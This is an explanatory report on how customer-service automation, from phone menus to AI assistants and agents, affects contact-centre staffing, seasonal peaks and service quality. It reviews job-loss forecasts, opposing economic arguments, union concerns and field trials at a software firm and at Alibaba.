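# Customer-service automation: its effects on staffing, seasonal peaks and service quality

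## How a contact centre is staffed and where automation enters

A contact centre answers customers by phone, chat, email or message, and one that works mainly by phone is a call centre. Banks, airlines, shops and tax authorities run them, and many pay an outside firm to do so. The people who answer are called representatives. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 survey of the field by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, puts their salaries at 60% to 70% of operating expenses. The United States had about 1.55 million representatives in 1999, more than 1.4% of private-sector employment. Employers have therefore tried for decades to pass some of the work to machines, first with recorded menus and lately with large language models, AI that can hold a conversation in ordinary language. How many staff this saves depends a good deal on how the work arrives.

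### The path of one contact

When someone calls an airline, a phone menu answers first. It accepts key presses or speech and can complete simple requests, such as giving a departure time, without a representative. At many banks around 2003, phone menus completed roughly 80% of calls. Callers who want a person go to the call distributor, a switch that looks for a free representative with the right skills, such as speaking Spanish or handling international fares. If no suitable representative is free, the caller waits in a queue. Some callers hang up, which the industry calls abandonment, and some of those call again the same day.

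Handling time is the average time a representative spends on one contact, from picking up to finishing any work after the customer has gone, such as updating a file. It varies widely between kinds of business. At Connect for Health Colorado, the state's health-insurance exchange, it stayed near 14 minutes through the year to March 2026, according to the exchange's *Marketplace Dashboard* (2026).

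Sometimes the first representative cannot resolve a call and transfers it to another. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) reports that 2.6% of the contacts that staff handled at a large US bank needed a second representative. Those records are about two decades old, and other centres transfer far more. At a comparable bank, individual representatives transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of calls of a single type. A short first conversation that ends in a transfer can take more staff time overall than a longer one that resolves the problem.

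A chat follows much the same route. On Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site in China, a scripted chatbot formerly sorted the customer's problem and tried to settle it before a worker took over (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). The worker then followed a decision tree of set replies and actions. Unlike on the phone, a representative can serve several customers at once, usually two or three (Koole and Li, 2021, *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning*), which planners call chat concurrency. Each chat lasts longer because the customer sometimes waits for the representative to come back to it, but the representative gets through more chats in an hour. The length of a chat is therefore a poor guide to the labour in it. Nine minutes of chat held alongside two others may take only three minutes of a representative's attention.

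When a contact closes, the centre often asks the customer to rate it, and the average of those ratings is a customer satisfaction score. Some firms report the share of good ratings instead. Taobao customers gave an average of 3.57 out of five in Wang and colleagues' data, but they rated only 17% of chats, so the score reflects only the customers who chose to answer. The other common measure of quality is the repeat contact, when a customer returns with the same problem within a set period. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact within seven days. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), which simulates bank contact centres from historical call records, instead counts callers who ring again within 24 hours. Repeat rates with different windows cannot be compared directly, and counting everyone who rings back for any reason is cruder still, since a satisfied customer may return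 to buy something.

Managers plan staffing around a service level, the share of contacts that staff answer within a set time. A common target is 80% within 20 seconds. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), however, reports a "level of service" with no time limit: the share of callers routed to a representative who eventually reach one. The IRS scored 87% on this measure in the 2025 tax season, according to *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Representatives answered 8.9 million of the 27.9 million incoming calls, but the 87% excludes calls that went to automated lines and callers who hung up before joining a queue.

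To answer quickly, a contact centre must keep some people free, because nobody can predict exactly when a call will come. Occupancy is the share of time on contact duty that representatives spend handling contacts, so a lower figure means more slack. Gans and colleagues give an example in which 2,850 one-minute calls arrive every half hour, enough to keep 95 people busy. With 100 people on duty, occupancy is 95%. But the centre employs 200 people, because each spends only half the day on the phones, so contacts fill less than half of the hours it pays for. An occupancy figure that counts all paid time will always be lower than one that leaves out breaks, training and other work. At the IRS in 2025, representatives on phone duty spent about 22% of that time, over 950,000 hours, waiting for a call. They could not answer letters between calls, because agency policy forbids having one taxpayer's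 file open while talking to another.

### Peaks, and how employers meet them

A contact centre cannot answer calls in advance, so its staffing has to follow seasonal demand. Shopping promotions bring Taobao up to one million chats a day. The IRS takes on thousands of seasonal employees each year for the American tax season, which runs from late January to 15 April. For the 2025 season, the unit that answers its phones and letters took on 4,824 people. Demand for health insurance support peaks during open enrolment, a period starting in the autumn when Americans who buy their own cover choose a plan for the next year. Maryland's health insurance exchange reported in *Language Line NTE Increase FY26* (2026) that interpreter-line calls about private plans rose 189% between October and December 2025.

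Contact centres have to start hiring long before a peak. Gans and colleagues put the time to recruit and train a representative at two or three months, sometimes much more, and Koole and Li gave a similar figure nearly two decades later. Centres also have to replace staff who leave. Attrition, the rate at which staff leave, exceeded 50% a year in many of the centres that Gans and colleagues considered, so keeping numbers level meant hiring the equivalent of more than half the workforce each year.

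Temporary hiring is the most visible response to a peak, and employers often combine it with overtime. *CSR II Operations (Temporary, Remote)*, a job advert that closed in September 2026, offered work from home answering general enquiries about health-care enrolment. The *Supervisor* advert from Maximus, a large US government contractor, offered six to eight weeks of call-centre work in the autumn, with compulsory extra hours on Mondays. The IRS's phone and letter unit worked nearly 1.2 million hours of overtime in the 2025 season.

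Other employers outsource the peak. The San Francisco Health Service System (2026) uses an off-site call-centre vendor during its annual enrolment period, and the city has required it to discuss this arrangement with the union. Outsourcing can also be permanent. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance for older people, gave Maximus a contract worth up to $6.6 billion over nine option years to answer more than 35 million enquiries a year, according to its *Contact Center Operations Contract Award* (2022).

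The remaining ways to handle a peak require customers to wait, either for a callback or on hold. Since 2019 the IRS has offered some callers a callback instead of holding, which moves the work to a quieter hour but doesn't reduce it. Some centres accept longer holds at busy times. Colorado's exchange counts a call as answered in time if somebody picks up within 180 seconds for most of the year, but allows 300 seconds from November to January. Waits also lengthen when the standard stays the same. GAO (2026) found that the average IRS wait rose from three minutes to eight when the agency had fewer staff for the 2026 season.

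### Who speaks to the customer

Automation enters this path in different places, and the clearest way to sort it is by who does the talking.

Older self-service systems follow a fixed script. Phone menus date from the 1970s, but at first they were too expensive and complex for most call centres. Scripted chatbots became common on websites and messaging services in the 2010s. Both keep whole contacts out of the queue for staff. Managers track this as containment, the share of contacts that never reach a person, so a caller who gives up in the menu counts the same as one who got an answer.

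An AI assistant suggests a diagnosis, a reply or a document to the representative, who decides what to send. Assistants that run on large language models reached contact centres around 2020. They affect staffing mainly through handling time, since every contact still needs a person.

An AI agent is software that talks to the customer itself and may also carry out actions such as a refund, though in much of the industry "agent" still means a human representative. AI agents that run on large language models entered service on a large scale in 2024, and Alibaba developed its own in May of that year. Human staff may supervise an AI agent. Alibaba assigned every chat its agent handled to a named worker, who watched the chat and took over if it went badly, while a monitoring program flagged the chats most likely to fail. Siddiqui and Perera assume in their simulator that an AI voice agent reduces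 the number of calls that reach staff, adds up to 90 seconds to the time staff spend on each call it fails to resolve, and changes the chance of a repeat contact.

### Tasks, hours, people and jobs

Much of the argument about automation comes from confusing the share of calls automated with the share of work removed. Suppose a centre takes 100 calls, of which 60 are simple and last three minutes each, and 40 are hard and last nine minutes each, for a total of 540 minutes of work. If software handles all the simple calls, it automates 60% of the calls but removes only 180 minutes, a third of the work. Average handling time rises from 5.4 minutes to nine, although nobody is working more slowly. Gans and colleagues described this effect for phone menus in 2003. A menu reduces the number of calls that reach staff and changes the mix, and a planner has to work out both effects before estimating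 how many fewer staff the centre might need.

An employer that needs a third fewer hours of work may not employ a third fewer people. It may cut overtime, end a vendor's contract, or keep everyone and answer faster. The IRS, for example, had 7.6 million unanswered letters and forms at the end of the 2025 tax season, and could have used spare hours to work through them. An employer that does want a smaller staff may not need to dismiss anyone. Because half the workforce leaves every year, it could shrink by a third within twelve months by leaving vacancies unfilled. Labour demand, the hours of work that employers want to buy at a given wage, can therefore fall a long way without any layoffs.

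Automation can reduce the number of people employed in customer service without reducing the number of jobs in a particular country. If an American company automates calls that a contractor abroad used to take, the jobs are lost abroad and the company's own payroll does not change. If a company sends its remaining calls overseas in the same year that it installs new software, the domestic job losses look as though the software caused them. A single firm's headcount can also mislead, because it may include people who are not employees. Taobao's customer service had around 38,000 workers in 2024, and those Wang and colleagues describe were independent gig workers paid by the chat.

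A high containment rate does not necessarily mean job losses. When phone menus were taking most calls at many banks, analysts estimated that the number of US representatives was growing by more than 8% a year. In January 2021, Koole and Li saw a strong incentive for companies to avoid calls but no evidence that the call-centre market was shrinking. They thought one possible reason was that organisations were moving other work, such as personnel questions, into similar centres. The effect of AI agents may be different, because the old menus handled only requests simple enough for a keypad.

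The same distinctions limit what an experiment can find. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise its AI agent alongside their normal chats and 345 to carry on without it. Because assignment was random, a gap that opened between the groups over the next 17 days in chat length, ratings or repeat contacts is good evidence of what the software did. The trial could not measure the effect on employment, because the number of workers in each group was fixed by design and a decision by Alibaba to hire fewer people the following year would have affected both groups alike. It also could not measure effects outside the firm, such as a rival losing customers or a contractor losing work. Alibaba gave the AI agent to all workers the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group for studying longer-term effects. Siddiqui and Perera point out more generally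 that a contact centre observes only the result of the change it actually makes. Measuring total employment in the same way would require assigning the software at random to whole companies or regions and following them for years.

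## Three views of what automation does to jobs and service

Without an experiment on that scale, anyone forecasting contact-centre jobs has to extrapolate, and forecasters start from different evidence. Software companies and industry analysts look at the share of contacts that AI agents already handle, and expect staff numbers to fall as it rises. Several economists look at representatives who get more done with an AI assistant, or at the long growth of call centres in the Philippines, and expect the work to last. Critics of automation look at the phone menu, which they say took people's jobs while saving companies little and annoying most of the customers who had to use it.

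### Replacement

The case for replacement is based on cost. If software can handle a contact for a fraction of what a representative is paid to do it, a company has a strong incentive to automate all the contacts it can and employ people only for the rest.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put this most boldly in a public conversation in July 2025, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He said some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone", and Thubron's *Sam Altman warns AI could wipe out entire job categories* reported that Altman thought customer support was most at risk. Altman described the change as having already happened. "There's no phone tree, there's no transfers," he said, in a longer extract published by Storyboard18, a business news site. "You call once,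 the thing just happens, it's done." He also said that the software made no mistakes, though Alibaba's AI agent had needed human supervisors only the year before. But he added that "no one knows what happens next".

Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents to other businesses, made the same case from his own support department. After cutting the department from 9,000 people to about 5,000, he said on a podcast, "I need less heads" (Fortune, 2025). *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the company's AI agents had handled about 1.5 million enquiries and its human staff roughly as many, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores. The scores are encouraging, but software usually takes the easier enquiries. If it did so here, equal scores do not show that it would do as well on the ones people handled.

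Other companies report higher shares still. Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* lists Heathrow Airport, where AI resolves 90% of travellers' enquiries, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where AI is involved in 96%. The figures for the personal-finance app Rocket Money and the business-software firm TeamSystem are between 68% and 80%. These percentages do not all measure the same thing, because AI can be "involved" in an enquiry that a person finishes, whereas Heathrow's figure refers to enquiries that the AI resolved.

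The best-known forecast comes from Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm. *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways* predicts that AI will cause 49% of current customer service jobs to disappear by 2030. Mitchell (2026) reported the forecast on 20 May 2026 in *AI to wipe out 49% of customer service jobs by 2030*, so it covers roughly four years. As worded, it counts only losses of existing jobs. Forrester also expects new jobs for people who build AI agents, check the quality of their answers or step in when they get stuck, so the total number of jobs should fall by less than 49%.

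Forrester based its staffing projections on assumptions about staffing ratios and containment rates, which it applied to two scenarios, one for two years ahead and one for five. It expects the deepest cuts at organisations that receive hundreds of thousands of enquiries a month or more, which mostly sell to consumers. Companies that sell to other businesses should lose fewer staff, because their customers' problems take longer to resolve and involve more exceptions. HR Dive reports that in the most extreme case Forrester modelled, a company with 1,000 representatives and mostly simple enquiries could need only 40 four years later. Max Ball, a Forrester analyst, told HR Dive that harder work would also shrink, because automating part of a ten-minute transaction cuts it to eight minutes.

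Ball expects much of the reduction in staff to come from attrition. He put average turnover at many contact centres at about 30% a year, and at 100% at Comcast, the American cable company. "Somebody will leave their job, and they won't be able to get another one," he said. Attrition of 30% a year would be enough for his headline forecast. A centre that hired nobody would have 70% of its staff left after one year and 49% after two, so it could halve its staff over four years by leaving about half of its vacancies unfilled. Attrition at that rate would not be enough for the 1,000-person company, which would still have 240 people after four years even if it hired nobody. To get down to 40, it would have to lose about 55% every year or lay people off. Attrition would probably slow as well, since new recruits are often the quickest to leave and the company would have stopped recruiting.

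If Ball is right, the damage will show up first in hiring. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that American customer service job postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall remain above theirs. It also describes a weakening link between the number of enquiries a company receives and the number of people it employs. A company could therefore grow for years, taking more calls each year, without adding representatives.

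Forrester qualifies its own forecast, calling estimates of job losses "all over the place" and expecting many contact centres to miss the automation rates that others project. Some centres will not let software handle work where an error could break a regulation, endanger someone or cost a lot of money. Others lack written knowledge for the software to draw on, or have never connected the software to the systems that hold customers' accounts. Even a successful project may not save money, because running the AI also costs money.

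The timing of these forecasts is also uncertain. Forrester had predicted that generative AI would displace 100,000 front-line staff at the largest global outsourcing companies in 2025, according to Smart Customer Service, but its *Predictions 2026* told clients that 2026 "won't be the year that AI transforms customer service operations". *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects half of the organisations that planned severe cuts to abandon those plans by 2027, and that only 21% of the 275 service leaders Gartner surveyed said they had cut staff because of AI. Both firms' forecasts could come true, because a company could drop a drastic plan in 2027 and still employ far fewer people by 2030 by leaving vacancies unfilled.

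### Higher output and lasting employment

Other economists expect automation to make each representative more productive and the industry larger. They start from the AI assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found in *Generative AI at Work* that representatives with an assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. An employer could use that gain to resolve 15% more issues with the same staff, or to resolve the same number with about 13% fewer hours of work. The finding does not show which option employers will choose.

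Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo, argues that when AI lowers the cost of professional work, customers buy so much more of it that the number of workers rises. He proposed this "Jevons employment effect" in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power.

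Slok soon applied the idea to call centres. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes him as saying that "companies are buying more of it, not less", and that a lower cost per interaction lets companies serve more customers and makes more markets worth entering. His main example is the Philippines, where call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts the same growth with Altman's prediction. In a note that August, Slok (2026) added that unemployment was still trending lower in both the Philippines and India, the countries where he would expect AI to do the most damage first.

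This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the years in Slok's employment series came before AI agents were in wide use, and a national unemployment rate depends on farms, shops and building sites as well as call centres. Growth in one country also does not rule out a decline in the industry, and Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

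Slok's argument also holds only if demand responds strongly to cost. Salaries are only 60% to 70% of operating expenses, so an assistant that cuts the labour in each issue by 13% lowers its full cost by only 8% or 9%. To keep all its staff busy, the company would have to handle 15% more issues in response to that saving. The elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in demand divided by the percentage change in cost, would have to exceed 1.5. If software removed a third of the human work, the number of calls would have to grow by half to restore the lost hours.

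It is hard to say whether customers would contact companies that much more. Some people now put up with a wrong bill because they dread the queue, and would complain if complaining were easy. A small exporter might start offering support in languages it could never afford before. But people generally call an airline only when they need something, and a customer whose parcel has arrived has no reason to ask where it is. One of Slok's colleagues, a partner at Apollo, takes the sceptical side. The partner's *AI's Labor Ambitions* (May 2026) uses customer service as its example of an industry that contracts when each request costs less to resolve but the number of requests stays fixed.

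The comparison with coal is also weaker when an AI agent handles contacts alone, because extra demand then mostly uses computing power. It fits AI that assists representatives better, since each additional contact still takes some of a representative's time, much as each additional engine burned some coal. With an AI agent working alone, human work grows only if the software passes enough of the new contacts to representatives, or if the company finds other work for them.

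Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, offered Rogelberg a different explanation for the growth overseas. When software lowers the language barrier, companies can more easily buy labour from other countries. Brynjolfsson had found that automatic translation of eBay listings similarly raised exports of goods by 17.5%. The incentive is strong because call-centre workers in the Philippines earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States. On Harrington's account, the software moves work between countries, so call-centre employment in the Philippines could rise for years even while the world needed fewer representatives overall.

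The argument is stronger for the contacts that software handles badly. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Rogelberg that AI may not yet be able to handle some complex problems. Even if it learns to, he expects certain companies to keep people on the line because their customers like to feel that somebody has listened. He also doubts that companies can keep raising the number of customers each person serves, since people tire as their caseload grows. Christoph Herpfer, another economist at Virginia, pointed out that the United States has 10% more radiologists than a decade ago, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that their work would one day not need people. Radiology is an imperfect guide, however, because radiologists are licensed doctors who take responsibility for a diagnosis, while most companies need no permission to change who answers the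 phone.

### Small savings and shifted costs

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, worry most about "so-so technologies." Brown explains in *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* that they use this term for advances that displace workers without much improving productivity or service quality. Their standard examples include automated phone customer service and self-checkout tills.

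They separate two effects of automation. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the added demand for workers in the remaining tasks, which can arise when cheaper production lets a company lower its prices or expand. The size of the saving matters. Suppose a company pays $5 in staff costs for each of 100 contacts, then moves half of them to software. If the software costs $4.50 a contact, the company saves $25. If it costs 50 cents, the company saves $225. Representatives lose 50 contacts either way, but in the second case the company has nine times as much money to cut prices, open new services or hire.

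Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the threat to jobs and wages comes from "so-so technologies", which bring only small productivity gains. In a passage that Quartz quotes, they write that "it is not the 'brilliant' automation technologies that threaten employment and wages". In their customer service example, automated phone lines raised productivity only marginally, companies needed fewer people to answer calls, and very few new jobs replaced the ones lost.

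Acemoglu gave Brown four reasons why a company may adopt such a system anyway. The most relevant to customer service is that the company can push some of the cost on to its customers, who wait, press keys and try again until they reach a person who can help. "Nobody likes it when the airline they're calling puts them through automated menus," he said in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2020). In his view, American airlines face too little competition to lose much business over it. The other reasons are that a company may see a slight saving and ignore the harm to the workers it displaces, believe exaggerated claims about the technology, or accept poor results now to gather data and improve later.

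The time customers lose can be worth more than the company saves. In the example above, if each of the 50 customers who now deal with the $4.50 software loses six extra minutes, and an hour of their time is worth $10, they lose $50 in total. That is twice what the company gains, but the company's accounts would still record the project as a success.

Acemoglu's customer service examples date from the era of recorded menus, and he accepted that a so-so technology can improve. He thought self-checkout might become truly efficient within 10 or 15 years. An AI agent that settled most problems quickly for a few cents would not be so-so. Still, he had not changed his mind by October 2025. Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) reports that he feared a future of "so-so automation" more than one in which AI took over everyone's jobs, because AI that powerful would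 at least raise productivity a great deal. Forrester's remark about running costs lends him some support, since an AI agent that costs nearly as much as a representative replaces workers while adding little productivity.

Trade unions make a related complaint on behalf of workers who keep their jobs. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members in 2023. Most said that AI tools had sped up their work, increased monitoring and stress, and lowered their job satisfaction without improving customer service. Barlow, a vice-president of one of the union's local branches, told Congress about the results and added that the tools take over management functions such as scheduling and performance evaluation. Dan Mauer, the union's director of government affairs, told CBS News that companies are using AI to "de-skill and speed up work and displace jobs".

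The survey records the opinions of one union's members about the software of 2023, and it had no comparison group. It does cover the strain of the work, which a count of issues resolved per hour doesn't measure. A representative who resolves 15% more issues may be working more easily or working harder. Software that removes the simple calls adds to the strain, because those calls gave representatives a rest between the difficult ones.

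In Congress, the campaigns for customers and for jobs have largely merged. Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet, who introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in the House with a Republican colleague in August 2025, spoke of "the frustration of calling customer service and getting run through automated messages" (The Washington Times, 2025). The Senate bill would require call centres to disclose when they use AI and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request, according to Senator Gallego's office. It would also require the Department of Labor to report on customer service jobs lost to AI. CWA supports the bill. When the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, proposed rules to bring call centres back from abroad, CWA said its own long campaign defended consumers' data and privacy as well as jobs.

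Ruben Gallego, the Senate sponsor, takes a milder line than the union. He told CBS News that AI would cause some unemployment and that nobody could stop it entirely, and he did not object to a good AI service as long as customers knew what they were talking to. He treats disclosure and access to a human as the remedy for the burden that automation shifts to customers. That remedy would help less at a public agency, where there may be no human free. A taxpayer who cannot reach the IRS also has no competitor to turn to, and so is worse off than Acemoglu's airline passenger.

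### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict comes from people describing different software over different periods, so they could all be right about their own cases. Slok and the economists who study assistants are mostly describing a person with better tools. Altman and Benioff mean software that replaces the person for the whole conversation. Acemoglu's best evidence concerns phone menus.

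All three views could be true of a single company. Suppose a retailer's AI agent takes over questions about deliveries. The retailer stops replacing representatives who leave, as Ball expects. Those who remain use an assistant and resolve more of the difficult complaints each day, and the retailer starts offering support in two more countries. Customers with unusual problems spend longer getting past the software, some give up, and the staff find the work more tiring. The retailer's employment falls at home and rises a little abroad, and its satisfaction score hardly changes because the customers who gave up never filled in the survey.

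The replacement and so-so views agree most about jobs. Forrester and Acemoglu both expect companies to need fewer people, but they differ on how much anyone gains from it. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, also accepts part of the expansion view, telling Channel Dive that lower-level jobs are disappearing but that AI is creating new kinds of knowledge work. Displaced representatives will not necessarily get those jobs, which may require different skills or be in another country.

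Economic theory offers a way to compare the three views. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) concluded that a technology's effect on employment depends on how much work it automates, how strongly consumers respond to the productivity gains, and whether new tasks emerge. Forrester's forecast mainly assumes extensive automation. Slok expects a strong consumer response, while Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about technologies that automate a good deal of work but bring only small productivity gains.

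Rogelberg cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks have high potential for automation, alongside the growth of offshore call centres. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, such measures assess whether automation is feasible and do not account for the economic, legal and social conditions that decide how fast companies adopt it. A job can therefore score very high and keep growing for years. Consumers may also spend the money they save from automation in other industries, so contact centres could shrink while total employment stayed steady. That would do little in the short run for representatives who lost their jobs, and the review criticises most economic models for comparing the world before and after a technology while leaving out the unemployment in between.

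### Where they disagree

The remaining disagreements are about facts, and seven questions cover most of them.

1. How much does an AI assistant raise a representative's output, and at what cost to the representative? The argument for expansion needs a gain that lasts and that does not come from strain. CWA's members reported faster work and no better service, which would make the gain look more like speed-up.

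2. How many contacts can an AI agent resolve by itself, and how much does each one cost after the company has paid for the failures? Forrester needs high rates of containment. If many customers come back with the same problem, or if the software costs nearly as much as a person, AI agents belong with the phone menu in Acemoglu's so-so class.

3. Are customers better off overall? Benioff's satisfaction scores suggest that they lose nothing. To test Acemoglu's claim about shifted costs, a researcher would also have to count the people who gave up, the time they spent trying, and the people who never used to call and now get an answer.

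4. How much staff time does automation release, and can an employer turn it into a smaller workforce? A forecast that relies on containment rates, as Forrester's does in part, can overstate the saving if the shortest contacts go first.

5. Does automation reduce the hiring of temporary staff for busy seasons? Slok, Acemoglu and Forrester argue mostly about employment in general, so their positions on peaks are a matter of inference. If seasonal surges consist largely of simple, repeated questions, the replacement view implies that temporary jobs should go early. On the expansion view, the employer might keep its temporary staff and finally answer everyone who rings. The critics would look for callers stuck with software at the moment when they most need a person.

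6. When a company cuts its customer service staff and credits AI, did AI cause the cut, and did the cut last? Apollo's May analysis attributes many recent layoffs across the economy to overhiring during the pandemic, with AI as a convenient explanation. A software seller such as Salesforce also has a commercial reason to credit its own product. Unfilled vacancies make the question harder still, because a company that shrinks that way may never announce anything.

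7. Has total employment in customer service fallen, and where? Slok sees no sign of damage in the Philippines or India, while Revelio Labs' worldwide count has been falling year on year for eight quarters. Even an agreed decline would leave open how much of it came from AI and how much from earlier overhiring, self-service websites or, in any one country, offshoring.

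## What changes when representatives work with an AI assistant

An AI assistant drafts replies and the representative decides whether to use them, so its effect depends on how good the drafts are and how often they are used. In field trials, the effects ranged from 1% shorter chats to 15% more problems solved per hour. Results also differ on whether experienced staff benefit. All the trials tested software from early 2024 or before, even when the paper is dated later.

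### What the representative sees

Suppose a business owner tells a software company's support desk that she can't track an employee's hours during business trips. The right answer depends on which version of the product she owns, which she may have mentioned ten messages earlier. The premium version can track hours remotely, so the representative would need to find the fault, but the standard version can't, so she would need to upgrade. The AI assistant processes the whole conversation and shows the representative a suggested reply, sometimes with a link to the company's technical documents. The representative can send the suggestion, edit it or write something else, and the customer sees only the message that is sent.

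The assistant at the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT family. The developer trained it further on the company's past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether it solved the customer's problem. The developer also marked top performers' chats so that the assistant's suggestions would resemble theirs. The assistant offered no suggestion when it had too little relevant training data, and it typically made none in 30% to 40% of chats.

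*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler assistant at Alibaba, which showed representatives a box with two lines of text. One line named the customer's problem, such as the status of an exchange, and the other proposed a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. Representatives could send either line with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. The software ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, and helped mainly with the opening of the chat.

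On phone calls, an AI assistant must first turn speech into text. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined an assistant at a Chinese power company that showed a live transcript, flagged callers who sounded upset and filled in part of the form that staff complete for each call.

### Technical support in 2020 and 2021

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 firm that sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies. Most of its chat staff work in the Philippines, many of them for subcontractors. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and staff spend much of that time finding out what is wrong.

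The firm introduced the assistant mainly between the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Of the 5,172 representatives in the data, 1,636 received it, and the firm did not choose them at random. Each person needed a three-hour online training session, and only two of the developer's employees ran them. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid long waits for customers. As a result, people doing the same job in the same office got the assistant months apart.

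The researchers compared how each representative's output changed after getting the assistant with how it changed over the same months among colleagues who didn't have it. Comparing only the two groups' output would have overstated the assistant's effect, because representatives who got it were resolving 2.0 chats an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never did. When the researchers adjusted only for month and location, the assistant seemed to raise output by 24%. After they also adjusted for each person's usual performance and time in the job, the gain was 15%, or 0.30 extra resolved chats an hour on a base of 1.97. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted to the end of the data.

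Managers decided who trained when, so the estimate could still be wrong if they favoured people who were about to improve anyway. Two checks make a large overstatement unlikely. In August 2020 the firm ran a small randomised pilot, and the 22 people who received the assistant made similar gains, though the surviving records do not identify the pilot's control group. The estimate also rose to 0.55 extra chats an hour when it was based on the date a representative's team first got access, instead of the date the representative did. The assistant clearly raised output, but the size of the gain is less certain than it appears from the single figure of 15%.

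Representatives handled 15% more chats an hour with the assistant, partly because each chat was shorter and partly because they handled more chats at once. The average chat fell by 3.7 minutes from 43, or 8.5%, which alone would let a representative fit in about 9% more. The average number of chats open at a time rose from about 1.7 (2.4 chats an hour at 43 minutes each) to about 1.8. Representatives solved 82% of problems before the change and 1.3 percentage points more after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The net promoter score, the share of customers who would recommend the representative minus the share who would not, did not change.

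Customers wrote markedly friendlier messages when representatives had the assistant, according to software that scored their tone, and they asked for a manager nearly 25% less often, from a base of about 6% of chats. Newer staff also seemed more likely to stay, with attrition among those with less than six months in the job about ten percentage points lower than the usual 25%. The attrition result is the weakest of the set because a person leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare people with their own earlier behaviour. The firm may also have given the assistant to people it expected to keep.

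New recruits improved much faster with the assistant. Those who had it from the start were resolving 2.5 chats an hour after two months, a rate that recruits without it took eight to ten months to reach. They might simply have been copying the suggestions, so the researchers looked at what happened when the software failed, as on 10 September 2020, when an engineer's test crashed the system and the suggestions almost disappeared. During such outages, people who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months still finished chats sooner. Only those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start kept this benefit. This is fair evidence that people had learned some of the skill themselves, although outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats.

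### Alibaba's trial: having the assistant and using it

Alibaba ran its trial on Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024, randomly assigning 2,895 representatives to have the assistant and 3,045 to work without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. Ni and colleagues analysed 2.56 million of their chats, including those from the four weeks before the trial. The chats dealt with refunds, exchanges, shipping fees and similar problems after a purchase, and lasted just under eight minutes on average.

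Access to the assistant cut the time representatives took to identify the problem by 7.9%, or about three seconds from an average of 36. It shortened the whole chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds from an average of 466. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the share of unhappy ratings (one or two out of five) fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days, 38% across the data, did not measurably change. The estimate rules out a change of more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

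These are the effects of having access to the assistant, which many representatives hardly used. Almost 18% of those with access never sent or adapted a single suggestion, while about 6% used one in every chat. Overall, representatives with access used the assistant in 21.5% of their chats. Comparing chats with and without a suggestion would wrongly make the software look harmful, because representatives with lower ratings used it more.

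Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose representatives with access to the assistant handle 1,000 chats. By the trial's estimate, access led them to use it in about 228 of those chats. If the other 772 went as they would have without access, the whole improvement must have come from the 228. An average rise of 0.042 points over 1,000 chats is 42 points in total, or about 0.184 points for each of the 228 chats. Economists call the 0.042 figure the intention-to-treat effect and the 0.184 figure the local average treatment effect.

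By the same method, using the assistant is estimated to cut the time needed to identify the problem by 27.6% and the length of the whole chat by 4.1%. The division is not exact here, because the researchers worked with logarithms and used a larger sample for speed. That sample included days when nobody left a rating, and in it access raised use by 25 percentage points.

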